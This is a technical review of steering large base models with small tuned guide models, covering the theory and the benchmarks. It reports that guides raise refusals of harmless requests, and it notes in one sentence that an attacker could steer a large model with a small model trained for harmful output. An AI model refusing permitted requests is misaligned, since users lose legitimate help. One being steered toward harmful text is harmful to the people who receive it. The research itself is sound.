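# Limits of using a small aligned model to guide a larger base model

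## What small-model guidance is and what counts as failure

Small-model guidance steers a large language model, called the *base model*, while it generates text, without changing its parameters. The steering comes from a second, usually much smaller model, called the *guide model*, which its developers have already tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The aim is to tune one small model, which takes little compute, and use it to guide many large ones. This often works, but sometimes the guide's influence is weakened or distorted, and some pairs produce worse text together than either model does alone.

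### Tokens, probabilities and logits

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model picks a token, either at random in proportion to these probabilities or by always taking the most likely one, then adds it to the text and predicts again. Because each prediction depends on the earlier tokens, changing one early word can change the rest of the answer.

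Before it produces probabilities, the network produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and a standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. In the example, the logit of "all" is higher than that of "the" by ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29. Adding 1 to the logit of "the" multiplies its weight by about 2.72. After the four probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, "the" has probability 0.57 and "all" has 0.28, so adding 1 to a single logit has changed the most likely word.

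### Pretraining, tuning and the cost of tuning

A developer first trains the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This step, called *pretraining*, gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually release models in several sizes. Such a series, for example Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is called a *model family*. Its members have similar training data and share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

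A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it does not always answer the question it is given. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports that Llama-2-70b, given a word problem about three people eating apple slices, wrote a wrong sum and then started the question over. *Instruction tuning* corrects much of this by further training the model on hundreds of thousands of questions or other instructions, paired with answers. *Preference tuning* usually follows. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward function represents their preferences. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formulation, in which training raises the expected reward while a constraint keeps the model close to where it started.

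Doing all this to the large model itself is called *direct tuning*, and it is the standard for judging guidance. It is expensive, and a developer has to pay again for every model size in every family. Fei and colleagues cite Tulu 3 405B, whose reinforcement-learning stage alone took 11,776 hours on H100 graphics processors, or sixteen months on one processor. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, expect the burden to grow as models get larger. Anyone who wants different behaviour needs another training run, and Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can retrain a large model for each person's preferences. Some users cannot tune the model at all because its developer keeps the parameters private.

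Skipping the tuning also gives up more than it used to. Capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the International AI Safety Report.

### Three ways to steer

One way is to shift the base model's logits, which is generally called *logit-offset guidance*. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) do this with three models, which are the base model, the guide model and a *small untuned model*, meaning the guide before it was tuned. At every step, their method, proxy-tuning, adds the *tuning difference* to the base model's logits. This difference is the guide's logits minus those of the small untuned model. In their example, the question is "Who really caused 9/11?" and the answer begins "9/11 was really the doing of". The untuned base model, Llama-2-13B, gives weight both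 to "Bush" and to the first syllables of "terrorists" and "extremists". The small untuned model favours the conspiracy theory and the guide favours the truth, so adding the tuning difference lowers the logit for "Bush" and raises those for the true continuations.

In *token substitution*, the guide writes some of the tokens itself. In Nudging, the method of Fei and colleagues, it does so wherever the base model is unsure of the next token. One of their test problems asks how many of 43 children trying out for a basketball team missed the cut if 26 were called back. Llama-2-70b alone answered 21. When Llama-2-13b-chat guided it, the guide supplied the opening words "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's". The base model continued from these words, worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17. The *intervention rate* is the share of tokens at which a method uses the guide, and for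 Nudging it is usually around 10%.

The base model can also write all the text while the guide selects among its drafts. In the search method of Zhou and colleagues, the base model writes several short continuations, the small models score each one, and the search continues from the best. To summarise Reddit posts, they kept four drafts at a time, sampled four five-token continuations of each, and kept the four of the sixteen that the small models scored highest. The small models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and one of the base models they steered, Llama-3-8B, is more than sixty times larger.

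Shifting logits requires the base model's scores and a shared vocabulary, token substitution requires its confidence in its top choice, and choosing among drafts requires only its text. Newer methods combine these approaches. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) proposes BlendIn, which averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain tokens where Nudging would let the small model choose the token. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) blends probabilities for the first few tokens of several drafts, lets the base model finish each one, and has a small judge model pick the safest.

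Guidance differs from weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one. That training changes the strong model's parameters, and the weak model is no longer needed afterwards. In guidance, the large model's parameters stay fixed, and the small model has to run every time the large one generates text.

### Four grades of failure

Whether guidance has failed depends on the comparison. Four matter, in rough order of severity:

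1. The guided model does worse than the directly tuned large model.
2. It does worse than the guide model alone.
3. It does worse than the base model with no guidance.
4. It writes incoherent or otherwise unusable text.

Falling short of direct tuning is common and often tolerable. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, Llama-2-70B solved 9.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems unguided and 32.0% with a 7B guide. Meta's directly tuned 70B model solved 51.8%. The usual summary is the *gap closed*, the share of the distance between the base model and the directly tuned model that guidance recovers:

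$$\frac{32.0 - 9.6}{51.8 - 9.6} \approx 53\%$$

The average over their five measures was much better, at 88%. Even on arithmetic, a user who cannot tune the 70B model may find the 32% useful, since the guide alone reached 23.0%. Gan and colleagues, who propose such a method, accept that these methods cannot yet fully replace tuning.

Scoring below the guide alone is more serious, because it removes the reason for using the method. Users run the large model alongside the guide, and proxy-tuning adds a third model, because they expect the large model's knowledge to improve on what the guide could write by itself. If the guide scores higher alone, users can get better answers and save most of the computation by running only the guide.

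Guidance can close most of the gap between a large base model and its directly tuned version, yet leave the large model worse than its small guide. Liu and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B with a 7B model specialised in Python and measured how often at least one of ten attempts at a programming problem passed its tests. Guidance raised the rate from 33.7% to 65.7%, closing 71% of the gap to the 78.6% achieved by direct tuning, but the 7B guide alone reached 68.9%.

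Fei and colleagues found the same problem in the later Llama 3 family. Guided by the tuned 8B model, Llama-3-70b solved 68.5% of the arithmetic problems, while the guide alone solved 73.3%. They attribute this to Llama 3's post-training, which directly strengthens skills such as mathematics and coding and so gives the small tuned model abilities that the large untuned one lacks. On general-knowledge questions, the same pair scored slightly higher than the guide alone, 66.2% to 64.9%. Failure therefore has to be judged separately for each pair of models and each task.

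Guidance can also make a base model's answers worse. Gan and colleagues ran Nudging on nine models and six benchmarks and found many pairs in which the base model did better unguided. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma-2-9b got 58% right by itself and its guide, Qwen3-1.7B, got 48%, but together they got 40%. That test used only 100 questions, but sampling error would not easily explain a drop of eighteen points, and the pair still reached only 44% on the full question set. In other cases where the base model is better than the guide, the pair can score between the two, doing worse than the base model but better than the guide.

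Unusable text takes several forms, one of which is repeating the prompt. Fei and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27b for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Without a guide, the model made a repetitive attempt. With a small guide model, it replied "You are a helpful assistant", the first line of the prompt.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, describe a more serious failure. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, answered 79.0% of school arithmetic problems correctly by itself but only 27.7% when guided by Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. A model ends its answer by writing a *stop token*. The guidance overrode that token, so the model kept writing after the correct result, and the grading program, which reads the last number, picked up a wrong one. The right answer appeared but was not last in 61.3% of guided outputs, compared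 with 11.5% of unguided ones. A person reading the full output could recover many of those answers, but software that needs the last number could not.

Safety benchmarks can even count incoherent or repetitive text as a success. When Chawla and colleagues gave harmful requests to the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, it refused 16.9% of them, yet the benchmarks' own judges scored 49.1% of its outputs as safe. The difference came from such text, which is harmless only because it is unusable.

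### What might transfer

Much of this literature uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. Fei and colleagues state in a footnote that they primarily mean getting models to follow instructions, not making them conform to human values or norms. A guide might transfer at least four things to a base model: format and tone, helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, and wider values. Successfully transferring one is weak evidence about whether the others transferred.

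Format seems to transfer most readily. Liu and colleagues tuned a 7B model on arithmetic solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs. The large models it guided used this format in more than 99.7% of answers, although only the small model had been trained on it. Arithmetic ability transferred less completely. The guided 70B model solved 53.9% of the problems, while a 70B model with the same training solved 67.9%.

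Helpfulness means that the answer does what the user needed. It is hard to separate cleanly from format, because a change in presentation, such as writing out the steps, can also lead to the right answer. When asked what a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs, Llama-2-13B answered only "$16", which is wrong. Under guidance from the 7B chat model, it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, $18.

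A small guide can make a base model refuse much more often without giving it much judgement about when to refuse. Across five base models, Chawla and colleagues raised the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.1% to 91.5%. But Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest, which they use to measure refusal of harmless requests, also rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. They attribute this increase to the guide's own tendency to refuse.

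Helpfulness and refusal can also move in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues replaced a guide that checks every token with one that steps in only when it is confident, and measured helpfulness and harmlessness separately. With Mistral-7B-v0.2 on one set of safety prompts, the new guide won on helpfulness by 28.9 percentage points and lost on harmlessness by 19.6. The combined preference score showed a gain of 4.7, so the loss can't be seen from that score alone.

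Wider values, such as fairness between groups or the handling of moral disagreement, are the least tested of the four. Fei and colleagues say they have not thoroughly evaluated whether Nudging can reconcile diverse human values or reduce bias and hallucination. They add that replacing a directly tuned model with a guided one might cause new harms, including discrimination against some populations. They also warn that an attacker could use Nudging to steer a large model with a small one trained to produce harmful text.

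## The argument that a small model's tuning carries over

The usual justification for adding the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions to a large model comes from Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They call their method *emulated fine-tuning* because it tries to reproduce what the large model would write after tuning. Most of the derivation is exact, but applying a quantity measured on two small models to a large one is an assumption.

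### Tuning as reward with a penalty

Suppose a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training for high reward alone would go wrong even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would be to write the single highest-scoring text every time. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its pretrained version:

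$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the pretrained model, $p$ is the model in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers sampled from $p$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/p_0)$ over those same answers, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the pretrained model.

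This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all possible answers. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and gives a new distribution:

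$$p^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to maximise is now $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the pretrained model and the reward. The quantity is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $p$ equals $p^*$.

The ideal tuned model multiplies the pretrained probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If an answer scores one point more than another, tuning raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of 2.72 when $\beta$ is 1, and 7.39 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that view, tuning only reweights answers the pretrained model could already write, so one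 might hope to apply the reweighting from one model to another.

### Reading a reward off a tuned model

Solving the last formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The final term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a constant to a reward leaves the optimal tuned model unchanged, so we can drop the term. If we measure the reward in units of $\beta$, the remaining term is log(tuned/untuned), called the *implicit reward*. Anyone who has both versions of a model can compute it without seeing the reward used in training.

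This interpretation does not require the model to have been tuned with a reward. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to Vicuna, whose developers tuned it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and to Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained partly by reinforcement learning.

That generality follows from arithmetic, since for any two models the tuned probability equals the untuned probability times the ratio of tuned to untuned. It is therefore no evidence that a particular training run maximised anything. The ratio does contain information about the training. *Diff Mining* (2026) tries to identify what a tuned model has learned by subtracting its base model's logits from its own and ranking the tokens that most often show the largest changes. But those are the changes that tuning made to one model, and guidance needs them to suit a different one.

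### Moving the ratio to a larger model

Mitchell and colleagues take the implicit reward from the small pair and put the large base model where the small pretrained one used to be:

$$p_{\text{result}}(y|x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(y|x)\times\frac{p_{\text{guide}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y|x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{small}}$ is the small untuned model, and $\propto$ means that the products still need rescaling to sum to one. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) describes this step as introducing a small-size implicit reward for large tuned models. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) restates it as keeping the reward and changing the model from which the penalty measures departures. The formula is therefore the exact solution to the problem of scoring well on the small pair's reward while staying close to the large base model. Direct tuning solves a different problem, and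 nothing so far guarantees that the two solutions agree.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the common intuition that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mostly changes how it uses that knowledge. If so, the small pair's ratio reflects habits such as replying to the question and showing the working, which should suit a model of any size and so carry over to a larger one.

Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they looked at which tokens proxy-tuning affects. In arithmetic answers, guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. On misleading questions, the words that gained most included "Here", "Additionally" and "common", as in "is a common myth". These results fit the idea that tuning mostly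 changes reasoning and style, but they only show the effect of applying the 7B pair's difference to a 13B model. They don't show whether tuning the 13B model itself would have produced a similar difference.

The formula passes two simple checks. If the base model and the small untuned model are the same, they cancel and the result is the guide. If tuning changed nothing, the ratio is one everywhere and the base model is unaffected. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026), which extends the argument to models that generate images and video, uses both checks to test its method. Any version of the formula will pass them, however badly the tuning transfers between sizes.

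### The same formula in logits

Proxy-tuning applies the following rule at each token:

$$p_{\text{result}}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(s_{\text{base}}+s_{\text{guide}}-s_{\text{small}}\right)$$

Each $s$ is a model's full list of logits for the next token. Taking logarithms turns the product in emulated fine-tuning into a sum like this one. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that all tokens share at that step. The softmax ignores shared constants, so the two methods are identical at a single token. Liu and colleagues took the rule, without using the reward theory, from DExperts, a 2021 method that steers text by adding the logits of an "expert" model and subtracting those of an "anti-expert".

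The three terms can also be grouped differently:

$$s_{\text{guide}}+\left(s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{small}}\right)$$

In this grouping, the starting point is the small tuned model, and the bracket adds what a larger pretrained model has that a smaller one lacks. The result is the same, but it is easier to see when guidance will not help. Liu and colleagues use this grouping to explain why Llama-2-13B, guided by a 7B Python specialist, wrote worse code than the specialist alone. The bracket there contains the difference between two general-purpose models, and they suggest that more general pretraining does not help a model that has already specialised, though they did not test this explanation separately.

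The second grouping also has a numerical problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that the ratio of the large untuned model's probability to the small untuned model's can become enormous for tokens to which both assign low probability. If the small model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the large one gives it one in a thousand, the guide's probability for that token is multiplied by 1,000 before rescaling, although both estimates may be poor.

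To fix this, they set the ratio to one for every token outside the guide's most probable group. Factual errors fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, when the group covered 95% of the guide's probability, but rose to 0.352 when it covered 90%. The filter seems to have made little consistent difference, at least for the Llama-2 models they tried.

### A worked example

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, as the question requires, but gives the wrong city. In a simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, the next token can only be the right city, a wrong city or a year.

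| | Right city | Wrong city | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Small untuned model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Guide A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Guide A ÷ small untuned | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.14 |
| Base model guided by A | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Guide B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Guide B ÷ small untuned | 1.00 | 4.25 | 0.07 |
| Base model guided by B | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

With guide A, the products are 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 for the right city, 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 for the wrong one and 0.60 × 0.14, or about 0.09, for the year. Dividing each by their sum, 1.29, gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07. The combination is therefore most likely to name the right city, although the base model alone would most likely have given a year and the guide alone would most likely have named the wrong city.

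This works because tuning tripled the probability of both cities. The small model gave the wrong city twice the probability of the right one both before and after tuning. The ratio of its tuned to untuned probabilities is therefore the same for both cities, so applying it leaves the base model's odds at three to one in favour of the right city.

Guide B is more confident, giving the wrong city a probability of 0.85 and the right one 0.10. Tuning has therefore raised its odds in favor of the wrong city from 2:1 to 8.5:1, a factor of 4.25. Guidance applies the same factor to the base model's odds. This outweighs the base model's 3:1 preference for the right city, and the wrong city ends up with a probability of 0.55. The base model's knowledge hasn't changed, but the confidence the small model gained in tuning has overridden it.

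The wrong city wins whenever tuning more than triples the small model's odds in favour of that city, which here means raising them above 6 to 1. This can happen even if tuning teaches the model no false facts. Suppose tuning only made the small model more decisive, by cubing the odds between any two options. Odds of 2 to 1 would become 8 to 1, a fourfold increase, and the wrong city would win.

A guide can be less accurate than the base model and still help it, because what matters is how tuning changed the guide. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Their small model answered 28.4% correctly before they trained it on news articles and 37.2% afterwards, far below GPT-3.5's 54.2%. Adding the change in the small model's predictions to GPT-3.5's still raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 56.5%. The conditions were favourable, since they had found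 the articles by searching for the test questions, and the method only had to reweight four answer letters.

### The error against direct tuning

Directly tuning the large model would give it an implicit reward of its own. Write $r_{\text{large}}$ for the logarithm of the directly tuned model's probability divided by the base model's, and $r_{\text{small}}$ for the logarithm of the guide's divided by the small untuned model's. Both the directly tuned model and the guided one start from the base model's probabilities, so those cancel when one is divided by the other:

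$$\log\frac{p_{\text{direct}}(y)}{p_{\text{result}}(y)}=r_{\text{large}}(y)-r_{\text{small}}(y)+\log Z$$

$Z$ is the sum of the products before rescaling, 1.29 for guide A and 0.77 for guide B. For a given guide, it is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the odds between any two. Apart from this rescaling, the error of guidance is the difference between how tuning would have changed the large model and how it changed the small one.

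Suppose that direct tuning would have given the large model probabilities of 0.72 for the right city, 0.24 for the wrong one and 0.04 for the year. Guide A comes close, with slightly too much probability on the year. With guide B, the large model's reward minus the small model's is 0.88 for the right city and −0.57 for the wrong one. The difference of 1.45 is the logarithm of 4.25, so the odds between the two cities are off by a factor of 4.25. This is exactly the confidence that guide B gained and that the large model, in this example, would not have gained.

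Someone using guidance to avoid tuning a large model cannot measure this error, because computing $r_{\text{large}}$ requires the directly tuned model. Researchers can measure it only where a developer has released both the base and tuned versions of the large model, or where they can tune it themselves, and the result may not extend to other cases.

Xie and colleagues prove that their method applies the small pair's ratio exactly, and they state that using the small pair's values in place of the large model's is a separate approximation. On a test of whether images match their prompts, guidance raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.68 to 0.90, while the 2.5-billion-parameter guide scored 0.93. Without a directly tuned 8B model for comparison, these scores don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the error term and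 how much from other limits on the large model.

### What a small error would require

The error would vanish in the ideal case where both models trained on the same reward with the same $\beta$ and both reached the optimum. Each implicit reward would then equal $r(x,y)/\beta$ minus a constant that depends on the prompt, so the two would differ only by a constant, which rescaling would remove. For whole answers, guidance would match direct tuning exactly, even if the two pretrained models were very different.

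The shared $\beta$ is the easiest of these conditions to relax. If the small model was trained with a penalty $\beta_{\text{small}}$ and the aim is to imitate a large model tuned with $\beta_{\text{large}}$, multiplying the tuning difference by $\beta_{\text{small}}/\beta_{\text{large}}$ corrects for the mismatch. Proxy-tuning has an optional strength setting that does this, though a user would normally have to find the right value by trial and error.

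Liu and colleagues varied the guidance strength from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers kept rising with strength, but the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model decline more questions. The strength setting scales the whole tuning difference, so turning it down weakens the useful and harmful parts together. In the city example, halving guide B's tuning difference puts the right city ahead again, with a probability of 0.45 against 0.31 for the wrong city, but it also raises the year's probability from 0.06 to 0.24.

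Instruction tuning fits the ideal case less well, because a model that learns from example answers has a fixed target. If the small and large models both imitated that target perfectly, they would end up identical, but their implicit rewards would differ because they started from different base models. Guidance adds the difference between the two untuned models, so it would move a small tuned model that already matched the target away from it. Real tuning is unlikely to get that far, but this extreme case suggests that the more completely a small model has learned its examples, the less a large base model can add. That would fit the disappointing result with the Python specialist.

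When the ideal conditions don't hold, guidance approximates direct tuning only if the two implicit rewards agree closely on every token that matters. If their difference stays within 0.1 of a constant at every token, each probability under guidance is within about 22% of its value under direct tuning. Agreement on average is not enough, because a single token with a large discrepancy can get most of the probability, as the wrong city did.

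Chijiwa and colleagues prove a related bound for replacing one pretrained model with another while holding the reward fixed. If the KL divergence between the two pretrained models is at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting tuned models differ by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the terms used here, the guided model stays close to the *guide* when the base model is close to the small untuned one. That is useful to someone replacing a model with a slightly newer version. It is less useful to someone who wants the large model's extra knowledge, because that requires the two pretrained models to differ. The bound also does not measure how far the guided model is from a directly tuned large model.

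The bound also assumes a limit on how large the exponential of the reward can be relative to its average. For an implicit reward that average is one, so the limit is the largest factor by which tuning raised any token's probability. For Guide B, that factor is 4.25. If tuning raised a formatting token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.9, the factor would be 9,000 and the guarantee would be very loose.

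*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares 66 tuned models with the models they came from and finds a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text. The median is 0.95 for randomly paired models of the same type and 2.2 for models of different types. As a rough guide, then, the change that guidance tries to transfer is usually smaller than the difference between the small and large models. These figures do not show whether tuning would change both models in the same way.

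*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) offers more relevant evidence. It measures how often models give more probability to the answer that a reference ranking prefers. Agreement rises from 0.625 for the tuned 0.5-billion-parameter (0.5B) Qwen2.5 model to 0.7705 for the tuned 7B model. If both were tested on the same pairs, they must have ordered at least one pair in seven differently. Tuning improved agreement at every size, but for the 0.5B and 1.5B models the improvement was within the margin of error. The tuned models' probabilities reflect both pretraining and tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about the tuning difference. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a very small guide has learned the same preferences as a large model would.

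### Five premises

The argument for guidance depends on five assumptions. Each can fail separately, and an assumption may hold for a pair of models on some tasks but not on others.

1. The tuning difference is nearly the same at both sizes. This is the error term above. It is most plausible for habits that do not depend on knowledge, such as replying to the question, and least plausible where a larger model would have learned something different from the same training.

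2. Whole answers can be adjusted token by token. The derivation concerns complete answers, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes an answer's implicit reward as a sum of tuning differences over its tokens. But adding up the possible answers is intractable, so emulated fine-tuning rescales the probabilities at every token instead, which is an approximation. A token's difference also reflects more than the token's own merit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for an optimally tuned model it includes the change in expected future reward, and a small model may expect a different future from a large one.

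3. The guide is reliable where it is used. Logit-offset guidance changes every token, including names, dates and results of calculations that the base model would have got right. As the city example shows, the guide does not need to be right at such a token, but its tuning must not have made it much more confident in a mistake.

4. The models' vocabularies and habits of writing match. Liu and colleagues do not require the models to come from one family, only to share a vocabulary, since otherwise the logits being added would belong to different tokens. A shared vocabulary may not be enough. The small pair has to continue text that is partly the base model's work, and if that text looks unlike anything the pair normally handles, its ratio may mean little. Xie and colleagues make the same point about images: outside the region that all the models cover, the ratio becomes uncontrolled extrapolation.

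5. The guide knows enough about the subject. Guide A could leave the choice of city to the base model because the desired behaviour, naming a place, did not depend on knowing which place. Other behaviour does depend on such knowledge. To refuse a request for a dangerous chemical procedure while answering a harmless one, a guide has to tell the two apart. If it cannot, its tuning difference will be much the same for both, and the base model's greater knowledge of chemistry will not correct it.

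## How much carries over within one model family

The first premise, that tuning changes small and large models in nearly the same way, is most likely to hold within one family, where the models share a vocabulary and were trained on similar data.

### Llama-2-70B with a 7B guide

Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-2, comparing guidance with Meta's directly tuned 70B model. They used Llama-2-7B-chat as the guide and Llama-2-7B as the small untuned model. The prompts contained no worked examples, and each model always generated its most likely token.

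There were five evaluations. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GSM (also called GSM8K) is a set of school arithmetic problems. ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group of people, and a classifier checks whether the model adds another. TruthfulQA provides two of the evaluations, a multiple-choice test and a test with open answers, which must be both true and informative. All scores below are percentages, and lower is better on ToxiGen.

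| Test | Base 70B | 7B guide alone | Guided 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report an average of 88.1%. The rounded scores in the table give 87%.

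This average is high partly because the untuned model does so badly. Llama-2-70B wins only 3.7% of the AlpacaFarm comparisons because it often fails to address the request. The 13B version, asked which famous actors started on Broadway, repeated the question until it reached the length limit. Any model that answers the question closes most of this gap. If we put the 7B guide's own scores into the formula, the guide alone closes 91% of the gap on AlpacaFarm and 76% on average. Using it to guide the 70B model, which is ten times its size, raises the average to 87%.

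A stricter measure counts only the gap between the guide's score and the score from direct tuning. The pair closes 70% of that gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on arithmetic and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On ToxiGen the guide had already reached zero.

On arithmetic, guidance from the same 7B pair fell further behind direct tuning as the base model grew. With a 13B base model, the pair closed 77% of the gap. Moving to a 70B base model raised the guided score from 26.4% to 32.0%, but it raised the directly tuned score from 32.4% to 51.8%.

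The 121% result needs some care. The guided model's open answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and were informative almost as often. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning damages some of what a model learned in pretraining, and that guidance avoids this by leaving the parameters alone. That may be right, but the chat models' scores on this test fall slightly with size, from 81.3% at 7B to 79.6% at 70B, so the directly tuned 70B model is relatively easy to beat. On the multiple-choice version, that model is nine points ahead of the guided one. If we count the 121% as 100%, the average gap closed falls to 83%.

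### Code and single tasks

Guidance did much worse on code. The guide was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which is Llama-2-7B trained further on general code and then on Python. On a test of writing short functions, the guided 70B model solved 70.7% of problems at least once in ten attempts. The base model solved 62.0% and the directly tuned 70B model 89.2%, so guidance closed 32% of the gap. The 7B guide alone reached 68.9%, so the 70B model added less than two points. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems from Stack Overflow, the guide alone scored 53.6%, compared with 50.6% for the guided 70B model. With a 13B base model, the guide alone beat the guided model on both tests, by 53.6% to 42.8% on DS-1000.

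Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining adds little to a specialist. Even if they are right, size clearly matters when the large model is itself trained on code, since the 70B specialist beats the 7B one by twenty points. Guidance cannot supply what the 70B model would have learned from that code, so the first premise seems to fail here.

Training on a single task gave better results. Liu and colleagues tuned Llama-2 on either the arithmetic problems or TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the same data and settings at each of three sizes. The 7B guide brought the 70B model to 62.7% on trivia, against 63.1% for direct tuning, and closed 76% of the gap on arithmetic. The pair beat the guide alone by seven points on trivia and thirteen on arithmetic. Trivia is probably an easy case, because the scoring requires an exact match. Much of what a model learns in training is therefore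 to give a short answer in the expected form, and the 70B model already knows many of the facts.

The near-perfect trivia result also depends on which tuning method guidance is compared with. Liu and colleagues tried LoRA, which uses less compute than full tuning because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. It brought the 70B model to 75.3% on trivia, far above full tuning. Guidance closed 98% of the gap to the fully tuned model but only 58% of the gap to the LoRA model. LoRA also beat guidance on arithmetic at 70B, by 63.0% to 53.9%, although guidance was ahead by more than eleven points at 13B. But training the 7B arithmetic guide took only about two and a half hours, compared with 39 hours for LoRA on the 70B model using the same four processors.

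### What grows with the size of each part

Mitchell and colleagues also tried the reverse of guidance, applying a large pair's tuning difference to a small base model. Comparing the two approaches shows which qualities depend on the scale of pretraining and which on the scale of tuning. They used Llama-2 at 7B and 70B, Falcon at 7B and 180B, and Llama-1 with Vicuna as its tuned version. Each combination answered 256 prompts from a set of everyday conversations and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors and measured helpfulness by estimating how likely a very critical user would be to feel completely satisfied.

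On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, the large base model with the small tuning difference scored nearly 0.7 on factuality, averaged over the three model families, and gained less in helpfulness. The small base model with the large tuning difference gained more in helpfulness than in factuality. A larger pretrained model therefore seems to contribute mainly facts, while tuning a larger model seems to contribute mainly helpfulness. This means a small guide provides only part of the helpfulness that tuning the large model directly would.

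A token-by-token comparison supports this division of labour. The guided model's predictions nearly matched the small tuned model's on most tokens and differed sharply on a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of these differences was in the calorie figure.

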